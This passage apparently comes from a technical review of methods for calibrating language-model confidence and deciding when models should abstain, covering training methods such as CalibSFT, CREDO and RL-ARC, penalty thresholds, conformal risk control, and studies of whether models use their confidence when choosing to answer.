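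The remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace the stated confidence in each response with a target:

target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 responses that are right) + 0.5 × c.

If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct responses get a confidence target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which matches the model's accuracy on the question, while correct responses still get higher targets than wrong ones. The model always or never solves many questions, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. To correct this imbalance, the researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. They train the model on the confidence in all of these responses, but on the reasoning only in the correct ones.

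Starting RLCR from CalibSFT instead of the original Qwen3-8B reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight others. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 elsewhere, and accuracy rose by nearly two points in both groups. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved. Outside mathematics, ECE across the five methods ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without CalibSFT and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it.

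These results support the main claim, but the study overstates how much clustering blocks learning. It reports that AUROC did not increase during RLCR training, yet on the study's mathematics benchmarks the RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. Clustering seems to limit learning from RLCR without preventing it. CalibSFT also cannot replace the second stage, because on its own it improved ECE outside mathematics from 0.47 to 0.25 but worsened AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

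### Reading a confidence instead of sampling it

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues against having the model write its confidence as a number, because sampling the number adds noise. If the right confidence is 0.7 and the model writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average is correct, but its mean squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. A model can avoid this extra error by consistently writing one number for each response, but in practice models use the same few numbers for nearly all responses. Sampling also weakens the training signal, because the reward scores only the number the model wrote and doesn't show whether that number should have been higher or lower.

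CREDO reserves two tokens, H for high confidence and L for low, and has the model end each response at the point where one of them would come next. It computes the confidence from the two tokens' logits, using the same formula as P(True). Because this confidence is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can minimise its squared error directly, as in supervised learning, while reinforcement learning continues to improve the answers. The target for the confidence again combines the correctness of the response with the success rate of its group. When CREDO updates the model's answers, it also gives more weight to surprising results, such as a wrong answer with high confidence.

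Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on programming. In mathematics, plain RLCR averaged 68.2% accuracy, an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.83 over three training runs. One run of CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93. CREDO's accuracy was 72.1% without the extra weight on surprising results. Training on programming and testing on mathematics gave an ECE of 0.117 with CREDO and 0.170 with RLCR. CREDO's confidences were also much finer, with 372 usable cut-off points in mathematics compared with 15 for RLCR.

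A change that needed no retraining produced part of the gain in ranking. For the models that write a number, Fan and colleagues also averaged all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the AUROC of a model trained only for correctness from 0.78 to 0.86, above the 0.83 of RLCR's written confidence. ECE hardly changed, going from 0.199 to 0.192. The probabilities therefore already contained much of the information about which answers were wrong, and writing a single number discarded it. Both methods require access to those probabilities.

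### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, and RLCR then rewards high confidence all the same. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore have the model state a second number, r, for its confidence that the reasoning is correct. They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward:

- if the answer is right, w₁ × (q − r)²
- if the answer is wrong, w₂ × r²

The first penalty keeps confidence in the answer close to confidence in the reasoning. The second discourages high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. No one grades the reasoning, so r depends on the model's own judgment and on whether the answer was right.

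For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.18 on mathematics tests and 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR. AUROC was nearly the same for both methods. For Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC had only a slightly lower ECE than RLCR in mathematics (0.15 compared with 0.16), but its AUROC was higher (0.83 compared with 0.76). On other subjects, its ECE was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

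Part of the lower ECE may come from a bias in the reward. With both weights equal to w, the expected reward is highest when the model states

q = p / (1 + w × p × (1 − p)),

which is below p whenever the outcome is uncertain. For w = 1 and an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the best report is 0.40. Smaller weights produce a smaller bias. A reward that favors understatement would reduce the ECE of an overconfident model even if the model learned nothing from examining its reasoning. It would not improve the ranking, however, so the higher AUROC of Qwen3-8B is better evidence for the method than the lower ECE.

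Lee and Lee also found that calibration training can reduce accuracy. A version of Llama-8B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs got 59.5% of the mathematics questions right after training with a correctness-only reward, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC. The proof for RLCR shows that the best possible model under its reward gives its most accurate answers, but it doesn't show that a finite training run will reach that model.

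All three groups trained Qwen3-8B with plain RLCR on mathematics as a baseline. The resulting ECE was between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for a correctness-only reward. The groups used different test questions, so the agreement is partly luck, but their results add to the original evidence that RLCR improves calibration.

### Adapting without graded answers

The methods so far learn from questions with known answers, which are often unavailable for the subjects users ask about. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Hamburg, presents SECL, which trains the model while it is in use, with P(True) as the target instead of known answers. SECL assumes that a model is better at judging a finished answer than at stating its confidence. Consistent with this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found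 that stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True) in all six of their tuned models.

SECL monitors incoming questions for a change of subject. When it detects one, it adapts the model over the next 50 questions. For each question, an unchanged copy of the model gives an answer and a confidence, and also writes some plausible wrong answers. SECL then sets a target confidence by calculating P(True) for the answer and adjusting it for the scores of the wrong answers, so that a model that tends to rate every answer as true doesn't get a high target. If the stated confidence differs from the target by more than one bin, SECL makes a small update to a set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and leaves the original weights unchanged.

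Hedna tested four small models on a sequence of school mathematics, general knowledge, school science and TruthfulQA. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions and reduced ECE by 56% to 78%. The adapted models had a lower ECE than the P(True) scores that served as their targets. Hedna acknowledges that calibration improved unevenly across subjects and traded off against the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

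The quality of the target also limits SECL. If a model has learned a false statement, it will probably label that statement true when asked, and SECL will then train it to remain confident. Graded answers should protect the other methods from this problem because they mark which of the model's answers are wrong, but what the model learns from them may not carry over to new subjects.

### What the training teaches

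Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered directly, without written reasoning. For each question, the researchers calculated two quantities from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Sample agreement was a measure of how concentrated the probabilities were:

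agreement = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / log(number of options).

Agreement is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, agreement is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Yax and colleagues used LoRA and a linear probe to train each model to predict its accuracy before answering, then tested it on whole topics left out of the training data. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the untrained models, which stated their confidence in words, and 0.73 for the trained probes. Some of that rise may come from replacing the stated number with a probe, but this effect is hard to separate from the effect of training because an untrained probe gives arbitrary values.

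On unfamiliar topics, the trained confidence followed agreement more closely than the accuracy it was supposed to predict. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical topics absent from its training data, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with agreement and 0.81 with accuracy. The difference came mainly from questions on which the model consistently chose the same wrong option. Its accuracy on these was close to zero, but its predicted accuracy was often high and never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing.

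Arithmetic gave the opposite result: confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with agreement. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas the medical test topics included whole specialties, such as ophthalmology, that were absent from the training. To check whether similarity explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five versions of their question sets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but agreement on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to agreement and further from accuracy as the distance from the training questions grew.

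The models also learned to follow agreement early in training and accuracy later. This order makes sense because agreement is available for every question and is a good guide to accuracy for a competent model, which is usually right when it strongly favors one option. To learn where agreement is misleading, a model needs examples of those failures, and the examples apply only to similar questions.

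A false belief can produce the same concentrated probabilities as a true one, since the model learned both from text in the same way. Suppose a model strongly favors one option on each of 100 questions and is right on 80 of them. If its confidence depends on how consistently it favors one option, it will report about the same confidence on all 100. Training on graded answers can bring that confidence to 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated for this set but still doesn't distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the 80 right ones. If the model's strong preferences are right only half the time in another subject, the same 0.80 will be 30 percentage points too high there.

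This could explain why RLCR is much better calibrated on HotpotQA than on unfamiliar datasets, but that is still a conjecture. Yax and colleagues tested only ten fairly small models. They didn't study RLCR or models that reason before they answer, and a written analysis might expose some errors that direct recall does not. But Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2022, when P(IK) transferred poorly to passage completion until they added examples of that task to the training data.

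Training a model to base its confidence on how much its answers agree is still useful. On unfamiliar medical topics, the trained models' confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, far better than before training. This training helps with questions that a model answers inconsistently. To catch errors that a model repeats, developers need graded answers from the same subject or a check that does not depend on the model, such as running its code or looking up the claim.

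## When to abstain: thresholds, penalties and error guarantees

Whether a system should give its answer depends on its confidence and on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. The relative harm determines a confidence threshold, above which the system answers and below which it abstains. Even with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.70, the system should abstain if the threshold is higher.

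### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and below 1. For an answer with a chance q of being right, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, give the expected score as

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is always positive, so answering beats abstaining exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.50, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.90. At t = 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970.

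The calculation also works in reverse, so a penalty of L points implies a threshold of L/(1 + L). The prompts in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) give the model only the penalty and leave it to work out the threshold. If a right answer earns r, a wrong one loses w and abstaining earns a, the general rule is to answer when q exceeds

(a + w)/(r + w).

One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes the confidence threshold for answering 1.4/2, or 0.70. Abstaining can also be harmful, for example if the user gives up. If an error loses 3 points, deducting half a point for abstaining lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

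The threshold t is the minimum chance of being right that each answer needs, not a target for average accuracy. He et al. show that a model which knows its true chances and follows the rule will have an accuracy of at least t on the questions it answers. But a model can also reach that accuracy while breaking the rule. If t = 0.75 and a model gives nine answers that each have a 95% chance of being right and one that has a 30% chance, its expected accuracy is 88.5%. The 30% answer still loses 1.8 points on average, so the model should have declined to give it.

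### Stating the threshold in the instructions

Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks adopt this scoring and state t with every question. Their sample instruction is to answer only if more than t confident, and it lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". With t = 0, the instruction is to make a best guess. (Their 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties, which were announced to candidates.

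Kalai and colleagues want the rule in established tests such as SWE-bench, because a few specialized tests of false statements can't outweigh the many scores that reward guessing. Stating the threshold t should also make comparisons fairer. A secret penalty favors cautious models if it is high and bold models if it is low, whereas one model can adapt to any stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. Evaluators can test for it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence number.

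Their 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develops the proposal further by rewarding abstention. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so the best decision is the same. They consider the reward easier to understand: if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

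It is less clear who should choose t. The harm from an error depends on the question and on who is asking. The *Nature* article contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how much an elevator can carry. Kalai and colleagues reply that a benchmark's threshold doesn't need to reflect the actual harm, since even an arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if the model is told what it is. This is a good answer for benchmarks but not for everyday use, where, as the article acknowledges, people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would then have to estimate how serious an error would be.

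Another objection is that models may be unable to use a stated threshold t. Moon lists three requirements: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare t with its probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. One test doesn't require access to the estimate. If the estimate doesn't depend on t, a model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one. Moon found that raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed how often small open models abstained.

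He and colleagues reply that a single model can learn the rule, and that an earlier attempt failed because its training method, GRPO, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns −1 at t = 0.5, or −9 at t = 0.9. After the division, both cases give +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, so the heavier penalty has no effect.

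Without the division, the values at t = 0.9 are +5 and −5, and the difference between thresholds remains. But high thresholds then dominate the training. To prevent this, He and colleagues multiply all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks the large penalties without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Their trained model abstained more as t rose, although its accuracy at t = 0.9 was only about 81%.

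A developer can also keep t out of the prompt and have a separate program show the answer only if the model's confidence is higher than t. Raising t can then never increase the number of answers shown, but the results depend entirely on the quality of the confidence estimates.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe what such a filter achieves. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For C right and E wrong answers to N questions,

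coverage = (C + E)/N and selective risk = E/(C + E).

For the twenty answers from the earlier sections, four thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 15 | 3 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.85 | 10 | 3 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 25% | 40% |

A threshold of 0.75 removes the five answers with a confidence of 0.50, three of which are wrong, so selective risk falls. Raising it to 0.85 also removes the five answers at 0.82, which are all correct. At 0.95, only the five answers at 0.98 remain, and two of them are wrong. Raising the threshold above 0.75 makes the remaining answers less reliable here because the most confident answers are not the most accurate.

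A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. If confidence is informative, the curve starts low on the left, where the system gives only its most confident answers, and climbs to the overall error rate at full coverage. For the twenty answers, the curve starts at 40%, falls to 20% and ends at 30%. Confidence scores that ranked all fourteen right answers above the six wrong ones would keep selective risk at zero up to 70% coverage. Declining questions at random would leave selective risk at 30% on average.

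The penalty determines which point on the curve is best. With 3 points off for each error, answering all twenty questions scores 14 − 18 = −4, while using a threshold of 0.75 scores 12 − 9 = +3. At t = 0.95 the penalty is 19 points, and using that threshold scores 3 − 38 = −35, far below the 0 points for never answering.

Terven and colleagues use an equivalent scale, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On this scale,

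average score = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t).

The score is positive only if the accuracy of the answers given exceeds the threshold t. Accuracy is 80% at t = 0.75, so the score is positive, but at t = 0.95 accuracy is only 60%, which is too low for a positive score.

### What ranking and calibration each contribute

A threshold accepts every answer above a given confidence, so the ranking of answers by confidence determines which combinations of coverage and risk are possible. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the best policy for the twenty questions would be to give only the ten answers at 0.82 and 0.90, nine of which are right, for a score of 9 − 3 = 6. No threshold can include those ten without the five at 0.98, so the best score a threshold can achieve is 3, with or without temperature scaling.

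Calibration determines whether a threshold calculated from the penalty for wrong answers is the best one to use. In the earlier example, where a single temperature corrected the confidences, 60 of the 80 answers at 0.90 were right, as were 70 of the 80 at 0.98. With t = 0.80 and the matching penalty of 4 points, the uncorrected system gives all 160 answers and scores 130 − 120 = 10. Tempering lowers the confidences to 0.75 and 0.875, so the system gives only the second group and scores 70 − 40 = 30. A threshold of 0.95 on the original confidences would do equally well, but someone would have to find it by trial on graded answers and repeat the search whenever the penalty changed.

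Terven and colleagues measured both effects using Qwen3-14B's answers to 2,000 trivia questions. They compared P(True), P(True) after Platt scaling, and a selector (a version of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer is right). The table averages results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, except for selective risk, which pools all the answers given.

| Confidence used | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
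|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| P(True) after Platt scaling | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Platt scaling turned a loss into a gain while keeping the answers in the same order. By reordering the answers, the selector allowed the system to answer more questions with fewer errors. Much of the selector's advantage in coverage came from the 0.85 threshold, where only two of the 2,000 answers passed using rescaled P(True).

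### Conformal abstention

A developer may have a limit on errors instead of a penalty for each one. Conformal abstention uses graded examples to set the threshold so that an error rate on new questions stays below a chosen limit α. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) does this with conformal risk control and measures confidence by votes among a model's chains of reasoning.

The developer first grades the model's answers to n questions. For any threshold, let k be the number of these questions that the system would answer wrongly. Questions it declines don't count as errors. The method chooses the lowest threshold for which

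(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. The guarantee assumes that the new question and the graded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 questions is equally likely. At most a share α of these questions receive wrong answers, and the new question is no more likely than any other to be among them, so its chance of receiving a wrong answer is at most α.

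With the twenty answers as graded examples and a limit of 20%, k can be at most 3, since 4/21 is 19%. Any threshold just above 0.50 achieves this, with 75% coverage. With a limit of 10%, k can be at most 1. Even a threshold of 0.95 leaves two errors, so the system has to decline every question. *Pause and Reflect* notes that always abstaining satisfies the bound, so meeting it does not show that a system is useful. Strict limits also require more data. To certify any answers at a limit of 1%, the developer needs at least 99 graded questions, even if the system makes no errors on them.

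Conformal risk control limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those that the system declines. At a threshold of 0.75, that share is 3/20, or 15%, for the twenty answers. Selective risk is 3/15, or 20%. The two are related by

wrong answers as a share of all questions = coverage × selective risk.

A system that answers only a tenth of its questions and gets half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit on the share of all questions answered wrongly. Its selective risk, the share of its given answers that are wrong, would be 50%. The two rates can move in opposite directions. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 lowers the share of all questions answered wrongly from 15% to 10% but doubles selective risk from 20% to 40%. The first rate matters to an organization that pays for every error, while a user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the selective risk.

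*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets a limit on selective risk and looks for the threshold that allows the most answers within that limit. This problem is harder because raising the threshold can increase selective risk, even though it can never increase the number of wrong answers. Conformal risk control relies on the number of wrong answers never increasing.

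Developers can calculate a statistical upper bound on selective risk, the error rate among the questions a model chooses to answer. If 3 of 15 answers are wrong, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is 44%. If 30 of 150 are wrong, it is about 26%. A developer who tries many thresholds needs a wider margin, because one of them may look good by luck.

Standard conformal prediction produces a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not limit the error rate among individually accepted answers. A high AUROC does not limit it either.

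All these methods depend on new questions resembling the graded ones. Terven and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Selective risk rose from 23.0% to 63.6%, and the average score fell below zero. A conformal threshold, which they did not use, would not protect against such a change either. Moon found that a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA let through too many wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, while one calibrated on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA.

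Grading mistakes also affect the guarantee. Terven and colleagues graded by exact matching against lists of accepted answers. In a partial review, an annotator checked 62 responses that this method had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The sample wasn't representative, but a grader that strict would make the fitted threshold too high, and the system would decline to give answers it should have given.

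### After a low confidence

A system can abstain without ending the exchange. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes abstention as a spectrum from outright refusal to an answer with stated doubts. Saying "I don't know" has almost no downside for the system, but the user then has to look elsewhere.

A hedged answer gives the user some information. Kalai and colleagues give the example of saying that a birthday is sometime in autumn instead of naming a day. The vaguer claim is more likely to be right but less useful, and the user has to decide how far to rely on it. They acknowledge that scoring responses only as right, wrong or abstaining provides no category for such answers.

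A clarifying question requires one more turn from the user. It helps when the user's request is ambiguous, as when someone asks about phones and means landlines, but not when the model never learned the relevant fact. A single confidence number doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The system can also search for the answer, pass the question to a stronger model or refer it to a person. All three take time and money, which the developer can express in the same points as the errors. Suppose t is 0.75 and the model's own answer has a 70% chance of being right. With invented success rates for the alternatives, the expected scores before paying for them are:

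| Response | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer anyway | 70% | −0.20 |
| Say "I don't know" | – | 0 |
| Search, then answer | 80% | 0.20 |
| Ask a stronger model | 90% | 0.60 |
| Ask a person | 98% | 0.92 |

Searching is worthwhile here only if it costs less than 0.20 points, while a person's answer justifies a cost of up to 0.92. A good alternative also raises the bar for answering directly. If the best alternative is worth v points after its cost, the model should give its own answer only when

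q > t + (1 − t) × v.

If the stronger model costs 0.20 points, v is 0.40 and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.85.

The success rates have to be measured on the questions that the system would hand off, which are usually harder than average. Kalai and colleagues note that a search may not yield a confident answer and may not prevent errors such as miscounting the letters in a word. A stronger model trained on similar text may share the first model's misconceptions.

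People are usually the scarcest resource, so the threshold may depend on their time rather than on the penalty. A reviewer with time for five of the twenty answers would review those with a confidence of 0.50 and could correct three errors. The other three errors would still reach users, two of them with a confidence of 0.98.

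## Whether models abstain when their confidence is low

A program can abstain whenever a model's confidence falls below a threshold, but a model that decides for itself when to say "I don't know" might ignore its confidence and respond to the topic or wording of the question instead. In the Google DeepMind study *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They studied four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

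### Confidence as a cause of abstention

The researchers made 1,000 SimpleQA questions multiple-choice, with four options each. In the first phase, the models had to pick one. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, corrected it with temperature scaling, and separately had each model rate its answer in words on a ten-step scale. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, declining to answer. They told the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

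GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first phase helped predict which ones. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline. Ten more percentage points of confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline.

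But GPT-4o's decisions to abstain matched its confidence only loosely. When it had to answer, it was right on 63.7% of the questions. When it could decline, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly. Declining removed about 23 percentage points of wrong answers but also about 34 points of right ones, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. With a ranking that good, answering only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident would normally give an accuracy above 90%.

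Prediction alone doesn't show that confidence causes abstention, so in the third phase the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak, all answered correctly. They subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other to get a vector, which they added or subtracted while the model processed new questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without intervention, 7.0% with the strongest steering towards confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest steering away from it.

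This shows that the vector controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the vector represents confidence in an answer, because the two groups of questions also differed in how probable the fifth option was. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the fifth option, declining, to the four answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to the choice. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so a shift of probability away from the fifth option is nearly the same as the choice itself.

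In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase had about as much influence as the threshold. The researchers estimated the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline, with both numbers in percent:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At a confidence of 80%, this means GPT-4o switches at about 46. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. The multiplier, which would ideally be 1, was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

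These results apply only to models and prompts that produce abstention. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. Gemma hardly reacted to the original threshold prompt, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. The small models Moon tested barely reacted to a stated threshold and may have had a similar problem.

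Token-based and verbal confidence each helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the other. The correlation between them was only 0.3 to 0.4, and verbal confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and adding either measure to the probe did little to improve its prediction of the other. Kumaran and colleagues infer that each measure captures part of a richer internal estimate. However, the activations were no better than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

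### A circuit for answering or declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that make this choice. They gave ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary facts. Just before the model wrote its first token, the researchers calculated

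margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention.

A positive margin favors answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. To find which of these components matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate that multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1. They first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to close all the gates and, in a separate run, to open them all. They labelled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under the closing pressure, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under the opening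 pressure. Between 2% and 12% of each model's components met one of these conditions.

Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and components that promote abstaining tended to be in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a tendency to answer builds up first and that later signals are often too weak to reverse it.

Their interventions support this account only in part. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced wrongly answered unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised wrongly declined answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components did the reverse. Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made the models answer questions they had previously declined, when it should have made them decline more. It also made the margin worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions,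 so the two labels describe the components only roughly.

The components are still useful for deciding whether to answer. A small classifier that reads their contributions raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. The same classifier reached 69% with randomly chosen components, and an earlier detector that reads the model's full activations reached 79%. Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The classifier cut the share of these wrongly declined from 32% to 13%, while the share of unanswerable questions wrongly answered fell only from 30% to about 25%, assuming half of the questions were answerable, as the reported averages imply.

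The DeepMind study examined wrong answers to answerable questions, which Nguyen and colleagues did not. The two studies involve different abilities. A model may detect that a text lacks the answer but still be poor at identifying which birthdays it recalls correctly.

### Announcing the payoffs

The easiest way to influence whether a model answers or abstains is to change the prompt. *I-CALM* uses a prompt that includes a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstains, it gets a second prompt for its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a correct answer. The table gives PopQA results for a plain question, an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and I-CALM.

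| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Errors among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 97.0% | 53.3% | 0.6% |
| | "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Plain | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| | "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.3% |
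| | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99.4% |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 19.5% |

I-CALM reduced errors for every model without the near-total silence that the simpler instruction produced in Llama. By the announced payoffs, however, the decisions were poor. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so GPT-5 mini's average score was

0.564 × (0.645 − 0.355) + 0.436 × 0.4 = 0.34.

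Never answering would have scored 0.40, compared with 0.45 under the simpler instruction. The other two models would also have scored higher by never answering, because answering is worthwhile under these payoffs only at 70% accuracy or higher, and neither model reached that.

Tests with more extreme payoffs show how little the models weigh expected points when deciding whether to answer. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 left GPT-5 mini's error rate at about 42%, although it should then have answered only when more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points reduced the error rate to 28.5%, but the model still gave about two-thirds of its right answers, earning 1 point for each instead of the 40 for abstaining.

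*I-CALM* also compares its prompt with a threshold on stated confidence, set so that the model answers the same share of questions either way. It scores each method by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers shown, then subtracting 1. It reports that the prompt scored 28.7% higher on average, but this combines a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini with rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, by far the weakest of the three at answering the questions. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the answers given were wrong with the threshold, compared with 35.5% with the prompt.

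All three parts of the prompt contributed. When the prompt didn't announce the payoffs, GPT-5 mini's coverage rose from 56% to 76% and its error rate rose from 36% to 43%. When the prompt didn't ask for the model's confidence, coverage fell to 25%, so asking a model how sure it is seems to prevent some needless abstention.

### Training the model to abstain

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B on prompts that each stated a randomly chosen threshold t, with a matching penalty in the reward for wrong answers. The model learned to abstain, but about equally often whatever t was. It even declined questions at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty.

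They then trained the model to state a confidence p and applied the threshold t afterwards. To reward p for all thresholds at once, they gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. This scoring leaves the best decision unchanged, and its average over all t from 0 to 1 is exactly the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues. Rewarding calibrated confidence in this way is therefore the same as rewarding good abstention over an even spread of thresholds.

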